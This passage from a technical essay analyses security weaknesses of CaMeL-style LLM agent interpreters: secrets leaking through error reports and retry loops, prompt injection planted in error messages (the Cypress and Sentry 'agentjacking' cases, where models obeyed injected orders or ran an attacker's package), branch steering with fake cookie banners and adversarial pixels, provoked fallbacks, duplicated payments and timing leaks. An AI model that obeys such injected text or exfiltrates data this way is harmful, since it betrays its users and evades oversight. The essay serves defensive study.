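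An agent that fetches web pages is far slower. At ten requests a second, guessing a random 32-bit number could take more than 13 years, but a four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possible values and would take at most 17 minutes. Much of the information an assistant handles has even fewer possible values, such as which of twenty colleagues has resigned. The bound on guessing also assumes that all values are equally likely, which is not true of passwords that people choose, so a program can test the common ones first.

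### The retry loop

All these limits apply to a single run. Agents often need several runs because planning models get field names wrong or treat a tool's text output as a list, and a retry loop lets them try again.

Garby and colleagues object to CaMeL's retry loop, which is ordinary Python code outside the interpreter that tracks labels. Each attempt therefore starts with clean labels, even though the new program depends on errors from earlier attempts.

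The desk program shows what can go wrong. Suppose `n` is 11. The first attempt fails, and the report tells the planning model that the lookup in line 2 went out of range. The planning model concludes, sensibly, that the desk is on the second floor:

```
second_floor = ["J", "K", "L", "M", "N", "P", "Q", "R"]
desk = second_floor[n - 8]
fetch("floor-plan-2")
```

The interpreter gives the string `"floor-plan-2"` no marks because the planning model wrote it, but the model wrote that string because `n` is greater than 7. One bit about the secret has left the interpreter in the error report, passed through the planning model's conversation and returned as a constant. This can happen even if nobody misbehaves. Even strict branch tracking cannot find the dependence in the new program, because it arises outside that program.

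A leak of one bit per run is no longer small if the loop can repeat it freely. Garby and colleagues point out that a driver that adapts each attempt to the previous result can extract the entire secret, one bit at a time.

According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's designers try to reduce this problem by censoring errors, but with no formal guarantee. How much censoring helps depends on what remains in the report. Python's error messages often quote the data that caused the error. For example, when `int()` fails to convert text to a number, the message repeats the text. If that text came from an email, an uncensored report would show the planning model a stranger's words, possibly including instructions. Removing the message text closes the widest part of the channel, but the report still shows that the program failed, and may include the error's type and line number. Without any of this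 information, the planning model can hardly repair its program.

The alternative is to move the loop inside the interpreter and let labels follow the errors. Garby and colleagues explain that once a tool has returned untrusted data into the loop's context, nothing removes the untrusted label, and a failed attempt passes it on to the next. The final plan also carries the label, so it cannot call tools that require trusted input, such as one that sends money. If the failure depended on a secret, the next plan would likewise carry S and could make no public calls. Garby and colleagues' own agent avoids this by testing its program on artificial data before running it on the real data. This also prevents duplicate payments, which can occur when a program fails after sending a payment and the retry sends it again.

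In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill and colleagues respond to the criticism by arguing that multi-CaMeL, their extension of CaMeL to agents that call other agents, does not inherit the leak because it does not retry failed executions. They are right about the outer loop, but a single failure can still reveal a bit, and a user who sees an error and rephrases the request is retrying manually.

A plan can also contain its own retry. Peters-Gill and colleagues publish a program that Claude Fable 5, acting as the planning model, wrote for a question about the sensors on an industrial chiller. The program sends part of the question to another agent. If the reply begins with an error marker, the program sends the request again in different words, which are also fixed in advance. This kind of retry is easier to control than CaMeL's outer loop because the error is a value inside the interpreter and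 can carry a label. But the second wording still reveals to the other agent's planning model that the first call failed.

Peters-Gill and colleagues write that information-flow guarantees depend on agents being confined in Lampson's sense. They doubt that listing channels and reducing their capacity will be enough once agents act more strategically and communicate in more complicated ways.

### Many runs of one program

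Birgisson and Sabelfeld, in *Multi-run security* (2011), studied an attacker who can run the same program again and again with different inputs. An agent version might look like this:

```
if n & probe: crash()
fetch("news")
```

The `&` operator compares two numbers digit by digit in binary. With `probe` set to 1, 2, 4 and 8 in turn, each run tests one binary digit of `n`, and four runs reveal the whole number. The attacker can choose all four inputs in advance. In general, a secret of *N* bits takes *N* runs.

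Birgisson and Sabelfeld tried this with a program that Jif's checker had approved and a short Python script that kept restarting it. The secret leaked at about one bit per second on a modest desktop, fast enough to extract a credit card number within a minute. Askarov and colleagues had estimated that a single run would take 18.5 days. Attackers have used error messages similarly against real systems. Birgisson and Sabelfeld mention an exploit of ASP.NET, Microsoft's web framework, that sent many requests and compared the resulting errors as a step towards breaking the encryption.

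Birgisson and Sabelfeld forbid any loop condition that depends on both secret data and attacker-controlled data. They regard a ban on all secrets in loop conditions as draconian. If `n` is secret, their rule allows a program that hangs when `n > 7`, because every run gives the attacker the same answer. The rule rejects a program that hangs when `n > limit` if the attacker chooses `limit`. They proved that a program that obeys the rule leaks at most one bit in total over any number of runs, as long as the secret stays the same. Their small language has loops but no exceptions, so an agent interpreter would have to extend the rule to every line that can fail.

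Even then, a retry loop would escape it, because each attempt is a new program. For example, four programs might crash if `n` is greater than 7, 11, 9 and 10 respectively. Each passes on its own, since constants in a program count as trusted. But if the planning model chose the later constants based on how the earlier attempts ended, the four programs together carry out the search in the table. To catch this, the interpreter would have to treat the constants in a retried program as if an attacker had picked them.

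Birgisson and Sabelfeld also describe a compromise by Demange and Sands, which lets loop conditions depend on large secrets but not on small ones, because an attacker can find a small secret quickly by trying every value. This suits encryption keys but would suit an office assistant less well, since many of the facts an assistant handles have few possible values.

### A ceiling for ten attempts

Even if the leak from a retry loop can't be removed, it can be bounded. The log₂ *k* limit still applies when *k* is the number of distinguishable outcomes of the whole loop. Birgisson and Sabelfeld extend the limit in the same way to many runs of one program.

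Suppose the loop allows ten attempts, stops at the first success, and gives the planning model no information about a failed attempt except that it failed. The first success can come on any of the ten attempts, or not at all. That makes 11 outcomes, so the planning model receives at most log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits, however it writes its programs.

Ten yes-or-no answers from a retry loop carry less than ten bits because the loop ends at the first success. The search for desk 11 would have stopped after the second run, with four candidates left.

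Now let each failure also report one of 20 combinations of error type and line number. The loop may succeed at once, or after one failure with 20 possible reports, or after two failures with 20² possible pairs of reports, and so on up to ten failures. The number of outcomes is

1 + 20 + 20² + … + 20¹⁰ ≈ 1.08 × 10¹³,

and its logarithm is about 43 bits. A ten-digit phone number contains about 33.

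| What the planning model receives after a failure | Possible outcomes | Ceiling for one task |
|---|---|---|
| "Failed", with no second attempt | 2 | 1 bit |
| "Failed", with up to ten attempts | 11 | 3.5 bits |
| One of 20 combinations of type and line, with up to ten attempts | about 1.08 × 10¹³ | 43 bits |
| The full text of the error | no useful limit | one message can quote the secret |

Cutting the detail in the report therefore lowers the ceiling far more than cutting the number of attempts. With the 20 combinations, halving the budget to five attempts still leaves a ceiling of about 22 bits. The ceilings also add up over tasks, so a hundred tasks that touch the same secret could reveal up to about 350 bits in total, even if each report contains only the word "failed".

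These figures apply to what the planning model learns from the reports. A website can learn more, since a program can make sure that the loop goes on:

```
desk = first_floor[n]
fetch("news")
x = 1 / 0
```

The program's last line, a division, always fails, so the planning model receives the same bare report whether the program stopped there or earlier, at the lookup. But the website receives a request only if the program gets past the lookup. Ten attempts of this kind can send the website ten bits, and replacing the lookup with a loop that counts up to the secret can send more.

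An honest planning model would write no such program, and it would leak far less than the ceiling for two other reasons. First, many of its failures have nothing to do with the secret. If it misspells a field name, the program fails on the same line for all sixteen values of `n`, so the report reveals nothing about `n`. Second, some outcomes are much more likely than others. If nine attempts in ten succeed, independently of one another, the number of attempts carries about 0.5 bits on average, even if every failure depends on the secret.

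Garby and colleagues prove a bound for LLMbda that supports this reasoning, since it implies that programs that rarely fail leak little by failing. The bound applies to two secrets that the observer is not supposed to tell apart. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probability distributions of visible results under the two secrets differ by at most the average of the two probabilities that the run does not finish. If a program fails one time in a hundred under either secret, the difference is at most 0.01.

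A rare failure may still single out one person or account, and reporting it then reveals a lot. Even if the planning model is honest, an attacker who can choose some of the data may be able to arrange which line fails and when. The ceiling is the figure to use when nobody can vouch for the planning model or the data.

### Errors as ordinary values

The remedies so far limit what happens after a failure. Language designers can also reduce the number of operations that stop the program.

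Tallam and Miller recommend that an operation which might fail should return a result with two parts, one saying whether it worked and the other holding the value or the error. The desk program becomes:

```
r = safe_get(first_floor, n)
fetch("floor-plan")
if r.ok: show_user(r.value)
else: show_user("Desk not found")
```

`r` is marked S whether or not the lookup worked, because its contents depend on `n` either way. The program continues, and the website receives the same single request whatever the value of `n`. The program tests `r.ok` afterwards, which affects only what the user sees.

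The result type turns a crash into an ordinary branch, which a program-counter label can handle. If the fetch were inside `if r.ok`, the interpreter would block it. But this would happen only when the lookup succeeded, so anyone who learned that the fetch was blocked would still gain one bit of information. The program is safe because it makes its public call before it checks the result. Tallam and Miller also want the success and error paths to take the same time and follow the same structure, so that the difference between them does not show in other ways.

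LLMbda uses results of this kind when it reads a model's reply. If the reply parses as valid code, the program receives "true" and the parsed code. Otherwise, it receives "false" and the error text. Garby and colleagues use this to build a repair loop that sends the error back to the model and asks again, up to five times. In their example, GPT-5.2 needed three rounds to write a factorial function in the unfamiliar language. Because the loop is an LLMbda program, the interpreter can track what passes through it.

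An LLMbda program can also avoid some refusals by testing whether a value may flow to a given label before making a call, and taking another route if it may not. But the language has no general way to handle errors, only a library with safe versions of some operations. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that programs cannot catch many other runtime errors, and that this put their agent at a disadvantage in their benchmark. A Python interpreter would need safe versions of every lookup, division, conversion and tool call. The planning model, which was trained on a great deal of ordinary Python, would have to use them consistently in place of the usual operations.

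Delayed errors, which Hriţcu and colleagues described in 2013, do not depend on its memory. A failed operation produces a special error value with the label of the data that caused the failure. In the original desk program, `first_floor[n]` would yield an error value marked S, and the fetch in the next line would still run. Any computation that used `desk` would produce another error value. Floating-point arithmetic already works like this, since zero divided by zero can yield "not a number" and let the calculation continue.

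The danger is that programmers often rely on an exception to stop something:

```
check_signature(invoice)
pay(invoice)
```

Suppose `check_signature` normally raises an exception for a forged invoice. In a language with delayed errors, it returns an error value instead, and the program pays the invoice if no later code uses that value. To prevent this, the planning model would have to make the call to `pay` use the result of the check. The interpreter could also block certain tools while an earlier error is outstanding, but then whether a visible action happens would again depend on the error.

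Labelled exceptions behave like ordinary exceptions but also carry a label. LIO, a Haskell library for tracking information flow, has them. According to Garby and colleagues, TypeGuard, an agent system written in Haskell, uses LIO to enforce its policies. If a lookup fails because of a secret, the exception carries the label S. Code that catches the exception then runs with S in its label, so it cannot reveal the failure by fetching a public page. To keep the rest of the program public, the programmer can put the secret computation in its own block. An exception inside the block does not escape. The block returns a labelled value that contains either a result or an error, and the code after the block runs in both cases. The program raises the error again only if it later opens that value.

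This is safer than delaying every error, because an exception still stops the rest of its own block. A failed check therefore prevents the payment as long as both are in the same block. However, someone has to decide where each block begins and ends, and if a planning model puts a public call inside a secret block, the call will be refused.

A few failures can't be handled by any of the three techniques. A program that runs out of memory or overflows the stack may leave the interpreter unable to construct a result or run a handler. Askarov and colleagues' crashing program used a stack overflow. An interpreter can set fixed limits on memory and recursion depth, but whether a program reaches them may still depend on a secret. These failures have to end the run, and what the retry loop reports about them counts towards the ceiling.

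## How can attacker-controlled data steer the planning model or its plan?

Anyone who can send the user an email or an invoice can try to steer the agent that handles it. If the attacker's text reaches the planning model, for instance inside an error message, it can influence the next program the model writes, which may contain any step the tools allow. Otherwise, the attacker can only influence which of the finished program's steps run.

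### A stranger's sentence inside an error message

Suppose a user asks the agent to record the total of the latest invoice:

```
mail = get_last_email()
total = ask_quarantined("What is the invoice total?", mail)
record_expense(int(total))
```

Normally the quarantined model returns something like `250`. But the sender can plant an instruction in the email that makes it return a sentence instead. Python cannot convert a sentence to a number, so the program stops with this error:

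```
ValueError: invalid literal for int() with base 10: 'a sentence chosen by the sender'
```

If an error message contains a sentence written by the sender and the retry loop forwards it unchanged, the planning model reads that sentence. No policy checks it first, because policies apply only to tool calls and an error report is not a tool call.

Many other errors also quote their input. When a program looks up a word that is missing from a dictionary of prices, Python's `KeyError` repeats the word, which may have come from an email. A tool's own error message can also contain hostile text when the input was harmless. For example, a search for a file called "budget" might fail with "No such file. Did you mean ...?", followed by the name of a file that a stranger has shared with the user.

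An error report is a good place for an attacker to put text, because the planning model reads it to work out how to repair its program. A sentence that looks like technical advice fits that context better than an order fits in the middle of an email.

Once the planning model follows the advice, the labels give little protection. If the sentence contains an email address and the planning model copies it into the new program, the interpreter treats it as an unmarked constant. A rule that recipients must be trusted then lets the email through. In Garby and colleagues' LLMbda, the address would keep the mark U, because model-written code runs under the label of the conversation that produced it.

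### How models have reacted to hostile errors

The two best-documented cases come from agents without a separating interpreter. In each, the model that read the raw errors also decided what to do next, as a planning model does if its retry loop forwards full error messages. The cases show how models react to hostile text when it reaches them, but not how often it would get through an interpreter.

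In the self-published *Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them*, Mikhalev (2026) tested an agent that reads failed runs of Cypress, an automated testing tool for web applications, and summarizes them for the team. His small page for orders was supposed to cut customers' delivery notes to 40 characters, but the test of this feature failed on a 407-character note. Cypress printed the whole note in its failure message so that an engineer could compare the expected and actual text.

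The note began as a delivery instruction and continued with orders for the AI assistant to treat the failure as a known fluke, leave it out of the summary, send the details to an outside address, and call the screenshot and shell tools. Another order was to open the summary with an alert to the whole chat channel and a link containing data from the run.

Mikhalev carried out 55 runs with three open models between 8 and 29 November 2026. One model acted on the note in 156 of 165 triages (about 95%). The other two acted on it in 12 and 9, but copied it into nearly every summary. Copying the note is less harmful than acting on it, but could pass its instructions to another agent that reads the summaries.

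The agent's access restrictions stopped every attempt. It had no credentials for Cypress, Slack or Kubernetes, the system that ran the software. It could read a run only through a controlled entry point and could post only once, through a separate notifier. But access restrictions don't stop an agent from leaving a failed test out of its summary, because that needs no network connection. In Mikhalev's design, the notifier writes the facts of the run, so the team doesn't depend on the model for them.

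The test used one note and one small application, and the models were probably small, since they ran without graphics processors. The 95% figure is therefore a poor guide to how a leading commercial model would behave. The gap between the three models is still informative, because someone who chooses a model for its summaries could easily pick the one that follows injected instructions.

The other case concerns Sentry, a service that collects crash reports from applications. A website's code contains a public key for sending these reports, so anyone can copy the key and send fake reports. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes fake reports with a "Resolution" section that imitates Sentry's own advice. When a developer asks a coding agent such as Claude Code or Cursor to investigate recent errors, the agent fetches the report, follows the advice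 and runs the attacker's software package. The package runs with the developer's privileges, so it can read the passwords and access keys on that machine.

Tenet counted 2,388 exposed organisations, which are possible targets rather than victims, and says that more than 100 agents acted on injected errors in controlled tests. Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, reports an 85% success rate, and The Next Web's *Agentjacking* adds that agents ran the code even after instructions to ignore it. Tenet is a security company that specialises in this danger, so independent tests would be valuable. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* compares the attack to indirect prompt injection, which seems a better description than Tenet's claim that it is a new class. The main novelty is how easily a stranger can write to the error log.

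In a later demonstration reported by SecurityWeek, Tenet's fake report went first to Seer, Sentry's AI agent. Seer presented the fake fix as its own recommendation, and a coding agent that trusted Seer ran the code. Tenet also had one AI session devise an attack on another. By Tenet's account, each refusal revealed what wording the target would accept, until the attack worked. An attacker who can see why an attempt failed can improve the next one, just as a planning model can.

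CaMeL agents have a similar weakness when one agent instructs another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL interpreter, and asked it to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The agent in charge included the summary in its written request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planning model treated the request as the user's and added a step to its program to email the data to that address. A planning model can therefore follow hostile text even when every agent has an interpreter. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevent this by requiring that requests between agents not depend on tool output. Error reports need the same rule because they also carry tool output to a planning model.

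### How much of an error to pass back

Filtering out hostile instructions is unlikely to work. Mikhalev argues that no filter can reliably distinguish an instruction from data in free text, and that a very strict one would also remove details the agent needs. It is safer to decide in advance what kinds of information an error report may contain.

| What the planning model receives | What an attacker can control | What the planning model can repair |
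|---|---|---|
| The full text | The words it reads | Most mistakes, including wrong field names and unexpected formats |
| The error's type and line number | Which error occurs, and where | Simple mistakes, if the line contains only one likely cause |
| A fixed code, such as "unexpected data" | Which code it receives | Little, though it can choose a more cautious approach |
| Nothing, only the original task again | Whether there is another attempt | Nothing deliberately, but a different program may happen to work |

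The attacker can still influence the plan after the text is removed. In the invoice program, suppose the planning model sees only a `ValueError` on line 3. It may respond as if the conversion were too strict and write a program that records whatever the quarantined model returns. The attacker has then removed a check, even though none of the attacker's text reached the planning model.

Some of the detail in error messages is harmless. If the planning model writes `mail.sender_name` and the field is called `sender`, Python's message contains only the name of the data type and the wrong field name, which the planning model wrote itself. An interpreter could label each part of a message as it labels other values, show the parts not marked as untrusted, and replace the rest with a neutral phrase such as "some text". The planning model would still get most of the help it needs to fix programming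 mistakes. But the choice of message would still depend on the data, so the limits on how many bits retries can carry would still apply.

Better documentation also reduces the need for error messages. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of the returned data to every tool, because a planning model must write the code for reading a tool's output before the tool runs. They consider this a modest job that developers do once per set of tools. With such a description, the planning model is less likely to guess a field name wrong.

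Repeated attempts can help even when the planning model learns nothing about earlier failures. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had planning models write several programs for the same task under this condition. On 60 desktop tasks that the underlying agent had already solved without protection, their system completed 25 at the first attempt and 39 within five. The benchmark's own scripts checked which attempts had succeeded, and a real user would need another way to find out. The approach also depends on the programs being different from one another. Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to write very similar programs each time, so extra attempts rarely rescued a failed task.

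The same experiments include a version of the fixed-code option. FIDES normally hides tool results from its planning model, so the model cannot respond to what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues gave it the answers to yes-or-no checks. They recognised that unlimited checks could eventually reveal everything about the screen, so they allowed only 15 actions on the screen, 70 calls in total and five uses of any one result.

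### Branch steering

Branch steering works even if the planning model receives no feedback. Foerster and colleagues introduced the term in work on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In their system, the planning model writes the whole program before any model looks at the screen. When the program runs, a quarantined vision model describes the screen and finds buttons. A function called `verify_hypothesis` compares the description with an expectation such as "a cookie notice is visible" and returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN. The program then takes the matching branch.

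The planning model has to prepare for many possible screens, so its programs are long. They averaged 39.7 branches, of which 24.2 depended on a model's answer. Programs for AgentDojo, where the tools return orderly data, averaged 3.7 branches, of which 1.9 depended on a model's answer. Each branch of this kind gives an attacker who controls part of the screen another chance to influence what the program does.

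Cookie notices are a convenient target because they appear on so many websites that nearly every plan for a browser task includes steps to find one and click its button. Foerster and colleagues built an attack in which an advertising banner imitates a cookie notice. When the program requests the notice's position, the vision model returns the banner's position, and the program clicks there. This takes the agent to the attacker's website, although the program has only carried out its planned steps.

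Advertising platforms often check where a banner leads. To get around this, the attacker can use a harmless intermediate site that does not check its own banners. One fake cookie notice leads to that site, and a second one there leads to the attacker's site. This works if the plan handles cookie notices more than once. Each search covers only the current screen, so the program does not detect that it is on the wrong site.

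Foerster and colleagues tested two defences. One gives a second model the page's underlying structure, which identifies ordinary Google banners as advertisements. But some banners contain their own page code, which an attacker can use to replace the word "advertisement" with a fake cookie notice. The other defence shows an independent model both the screenshot and the vision model's answer.

| Defence | Fake notices flagged | False alarms on harmless tasks |
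|---|---|---|
| Checking the page's structure | 6 of 10, in ordinary banners | 4 of 17 |
| Checking the screenshot with another model | 5 of 10, in banners with their own code | 3 of 17 |

The samples are so small that, with six out of ten flagged, the true rate could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly nine-tenths. The defences also faced different kinds of banner, so the results don't show which is better. Still, missing about half the attacks while interrupting roughly one harmless task in five is a poor result. Most of the false alarms were genuine cookie notices that the checking model took for fakes.

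Some attacks failed because of how the planning model had written the program. When the program searched only for buttons, it could not match anything in an ordinary banner ad, because advertisers cannot put buttons in one. More specific searches may therefore help more than consulting another model.

In a more technical attack, the agent never clicks the banner. Foerster and colleagues adjusted a banner's pixels so that the vision model, when asked for a link to a natural products database, returned the position of a link to one particular drug, along with a plausible reason. The agent clicked a genuine link on the page, so neither check found anything wrong. Calculating the pixels required access to the vision model's internal workings, which an attacker has if the model is openly available.

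All these tests ran without policies on values, because clicking at the same position might log the user in on one screen and delete a file on another. Tools such as `send_email` are easier to protect, so branch steering may do less damage with them.

The damage also depends on the plan. Foerster and colleagues point out that one wrong answer is enough to redirect the agent or get it stuck. To divert a bank transfer, an attacker needs at least two wrong answers that fit together, such as one for the recipient field and one for the confirm button. The user must also have asked for a transfer and be logged in. To steal data, the attacker needs a plan that reads something and then sends something.

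### Why branch steering does not break control-flow integrity

The main guarantee of CaMeL-style systems is control-flow integrity. Peters-Gill and colleagues define a control-flow plan as a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools run and in what order, given the values that earlier steps return. An agent has control-flow integrity if it stays within such a plan and only trusted information, such as the user's instruction and tool descriptions, determined the plan.

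Write P for the plan, *d* for the untrusted data and P(*d*) for the sequence of tool calls that results. Control-flow integrity requires P to be the same whatever *d* is. The set of all possible sequences is then fixed before the agent reads any untrusted data. But the attacker may choose *d*, and so may choose any sequence in the set. Noninterference for untrusted data is much stricter. It requires, roughly, that

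P(*d*) = P(*d*′) for all *d* and *d*′.

The program that fetched the news or the weather depending on a stranger's email has control-flow integrity, because the planning model wrote both fetches without reading the email. But it violates noninterference, because changing the email changes which fetch runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore do not count branch steering as a breach of control-flow integrity, and they acknowledge that the guarantee in LLMbda would rule it out.

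The narrower guarantee is still useful. The instruction planted in the applicant database worked by adding an email that was not in any plan, and system-wide control-flow integrity prevents that. But it does not make a dangerous branch already in the plan any safer.

### A provoked failure and a weaker fallback

Planning models often include a fallback in case a step fails. An attacker may be able to cause the failure deliberately. Suppose the agent pays invoices from suppliers that appear in a public register:

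```
r = look_up_supplier(invoice)
if r.ok: genuine = r.value
else: genuine = ask_quarantined("Does this look genuine?", invoice)
if genuine: pay(invoice)
```

A fraudster who is not in the register would normally get no money. But the fraudster can make the lookup fail by writing the company number in a form the register cannot process. A quarantined model then decides instead, based on the fraudster's invoice, which may contain instructions to answer yes.

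With a program-counter label, the interpreter would refuse the payment because `genuine` carries U. But it would also refuse to pay legitimate invoices, so the program needs an endorsement to be useful. If the endorsement applies to `genuine` just before the payment, it covers both branches and the fraud succeeds. It should apply only to a successful answer from the register, and the `else` branch should stop or ask the user, because a fallback should be no easier to satisfy than the check it replaces.

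A program that GPT-5 wrote for Foerster and colleagues is a less obvious example. The user, who had a drug information site open, asked the agent to browse "the natural products database". The program searches the site and checks whether the page now shows relevant content. If the check returns anything except OK, the program searches the whole web for a suitable result. Someone who controls part of the page, such as an advertiser, might be able to make the content seem irrelevant or just unclear. The agent would then leave the site the user had chosen and pick one from the search results, which may include the attacker's page. Foerster and colleagues did not test this attack, but the program contains all the steps it needs.

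The chiller program that Peters-Gill and colleagues published marks errors with ordinary text, the words "SUB-AGENT ERROR:", so anyone who can influence the start of the other agent's reply can fake a failure. The second request also omits the machine's list of sensors and asks only about chillers in general. The stakes are low in this task, but the same pattern would be dangerous in a payment system. A result type prevents the forgery if only the interpreter can set `ok`, because text inside the value then cannot change `ok`.

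Sometimes the fallback is hidden inside a tool. In the same experiments, some agents that could not find data for the requested machine or dates returned data for a similar machine or period. The program that had requested the data was already fixed, so it sometimes continued without detecting the substitution. No attacker was involved, but an attacker who could make the right data unavailable might exploit this behaviour.

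### Padded lists and exhausted budgets

An attacker can also change how often a permitted action happens. This program sends the minutes of a meeting to everyone who attended:

```
for address in attendees(notes):
    send_email(to=address, body=minutes)
```

An attacker who can edit the notes adds 500 colleagues to the list. The policy allows emails to colleagues and checks each call separately, so it approves every email. The agent still has control-flow integrity, because the loop was in the plan. If the action is a paid search or a text message, the attacker can run up a bill the same way.

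A limit on the number of calls prevents the flood but makes another attack possible:

```
for mail in unread_mail():
    kind = ask_quarantined("complaint or other?", mail)
    if kind == "complaint": alert_manager(mail)
```

Suppose a program reads the newest emails first, and the interpreter stops it after 200 questions to the quarantined model. An attacker who sends 200 harmless emails can push an older complaint past the limit, so the manager never receives an alert about it. The limit that stops the attacker from multiplying an action also lets them suppress one. The caps on steps and calls in Foerster and colleagues' version of FIDES could have the same effect if a series of fake notices used them up before the agent reached its real task.

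Separate limits for each sender would make this harder, although an attacker can use many addresses. For actions that affect other people, the interpreter can count the list before the first call and ask the user once, for example "Send the minutes to 512 people?" The user can see from the number that something is wrong. When a program reaches a limit, the agent should report how much work remains, because otherwise the user could mistake the unfinished task for a finished one.

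### Retries that repeat an action

A failure can also make the agent do something twice. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay three invoices from approved suppliers:

```
for inv in invoices:
    pay(inv.account, int(inv.amount))
```

The program pays the first two invoices, then fails on the third because `int()` cannot convert the amount "12.50". The planning model replaces `int` with a function that accepts decimals. The new program starts from the beginning and pays all three invoices, so it pays the first two suppliers twice.

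A supplier who sends both the first and the third invoice can cause this on purpose. If the third invoice is malformed enough that every attempt fails, a retry loop with ten attempts pays the first invoice ten times. The supplier does not need to deceive any model. The policy allows every payment because the account belongs to an approved supplier.

The program can avoid this failure by converting all the amounts before it makes any payment. Testing on artificial data first, as Garby and colleagues' agent does, catches ordinary programming mistakes but may miss a malformed invoice that appears only in the real data. Neither precaution helps if the payment service rejects the third payment.

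A more general solution is for the interpreter to keep a record of completed actions across attempts. When a new program repeats a payment that already succeeded, the interpreter returns the earlier result without paying again. It has to match payments one for one, since a supplier may be owed the same amount twice. Matching becomes difficult if the new program changes a detail, such as the reference text.

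Many payment services accept a unique key with each request and ignore a second request with the same key. The key should combine the invoice number with the supplier's verified account, because the sender chooses the invoice number. If the key were the invoice number alone, an attacker who knew a competitor's invoice number could put it on their own invoice, and the service would then treat the competitor's payment as a repeat.

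Repetition is harder to avoid when the agent cannot tell whether an action succeeded. Foerster and colleagues' system compares the screen before and after each click, and a plan can treat an unchanged screen as a failed step. A dishonest shop could accept an order without changing the page, and a plan that clicked again would order twice. Clicking a cookie notice again is harmless, but the plan should check the order history before repeating an order.

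### Plans that take orders from a file

Some tasks cannot be planned without reading untrusted data. A user might write "Do everything in `todo.txt`", where the file is a shared document. The planning model may not read the file, so it could write a program that follows whatever the file contains:

```
for line in read_lines("todo.txt"):
    tool = ask_quarantined("email, fetch or delete?", line)
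    arg = ask_quarantined("Which address, page or file?", line)
    if tool == "email": send_email(to=arg, body="Reminder")
    elif tool == "fetch": fetch(arg)
    elif tool == "delete": delete_file(arg)
```

This program meets the definition of control-flow integrity because the planning model wrote it without seeing the file, and the same file contents and answers always lead to the same calls. But whoever writes the file chooses the actions, their order and their targets. With ten lines and three tools, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences, before counting the targets. The program is in effect a small interpreter for instructions written by the file's author. The only restriction is that the author cannot use a tool the program doesn't mention, such as one that makes payments.

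Foerster and colleagues call tasks of this kind a fundamental limitation of separating planning from untrusted data. Their guarantee depends on the quarantined model having no control over parts of the control flow, and this program breaks that condition. A checker could search for this pattern, a loop in which untrusted data selects both the tool and its target.

Policies on values still help, because `arg` carries U and a rule can block the deletion of files whose names come from an untrusted source. If the interpreter also tracks a program-counter label, every call in the loop carries U, including calls with constant arguments. A strict policy would then block them all, and the user's legitimate request would fail.

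To carry out the request, the agent needs the user's endorsement. It could turn the file into a list of proposed actions, show the list to the user and run exactly what the user approved, even if somebody changes the file in the meantime. This works if the file has ten lines but not if it has a thousand. If only the user can write to the file, the planning model can read it directly and write an ordinary plan. The user then has to be careful about pasting text from an email into the file, because the agent will treat that text as the user's own words.

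## What can running time and outward behaviour reveal?

Two runs of a program can make exactly the same tool calls, with the same arguments and in the same order, and still differ in when the calls happen. In this program, both pages are on the same website:

```
fetch("news")
if n >= 8: summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise this report", report)
fetch("weather")
```

Both fetches are outside the `if`, so the interpreter allows them even in STRICT mode. The website receives the same two requests whatever `n` is. But if `n` is 8 or more, the second request arrives a few seconds later, because the quarantined model has to write a summary first. The site's owner learns one bit about `n` from the gap. Garby and colleagues' noninterference theorem for LLMbda does not rule out this leak, because it covers a run's final values and conversations but not its running time.

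### The program's clock and the outsider's clock

A program that can read a clock can measure the delay itself:

```
start = now()
if n >= 8: summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise this report", report)
elapsed = now() - start
fetch("news-" + str(elapsed))
```

The interpreter computes `elapsed` from two unmarked clock readings, so `elapsed` is unmarked too. The site's owner can then read the delay from the address, without network noise. An interpreter can prevent this by offering no time functions, and CaMeL relies on this defence.

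However, tools can give the program a clock even if the interpreter has removed its own. Some web pages display the current time, and a newly created file has a time stamp. If the stamp shows only whole minutes, the program can repeat the slow step until the difference is large enough to see. An interpreter that runs tool calls in parallel also provides a crude clock if the program can find out which call finished first. Tool designers therefore have to withhold such information, or mark it S once the program has handled a secret.

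An interpreter cannot stop outsiders from timing an agent's visible actions. A website's log records when each request arrived, and the owner can compare that time with when an earlier request arrived or when they sent the email that started the agent. Zhang, Askarov and Myers point out in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems* that there is in principle no limit to how much an observer can learn from the timing of even one visible action. The number of distinguishable outcomes grows with the precision of the clock and the length of the wait. A program that waits `n` seconds before its only fetch sends all four bits in one request. If the wait can last up to an hour and the observer can distinguish milliseconds, one request could carry about 22 bits.

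### What makes an agent's time depend on data

An agent's running time can vary for reasons that don't show up in its tool calls. For example, one branch may include a model call that the other lacks. A loop that asks the quarantined model about each private payment takes longer when there are more payments, even if nothing inside the loop contacts an outsider.

The length of an answer also affects running time. Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a 300-word summary takes much longer than a "no". A program can therefore leak something about a secret document without any `if` or loop, just by sending a model an open question about it.

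Each retry adds a pause while the planning model writes a new program. A website that never receives an error report may still be able to count the failed attempts from these pauses. If the policy requires the user to confirm an action, the pause may last minutes, which could show an outsider that the agent was about to do something sensitive.

These timing differences are very large by the standards of computer security. Tallam and Miller cite Kocher's work on timing attacks, in which differences of less than a millisecond could reveal cryptographic keys. They give a typical response time of one to two seconds for GPT-4, now an old model, so an outsider could detect a skipped model call with little or no statistical analysis.

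### Padding every step

Programmers of cryptographic software avoid timing leaks by writing code that takes the same time for every key, or by padding each operation to its worst-case running time. Tallam and Miller recommend padding for CaMeL but do not measure how much it would slow the system down.

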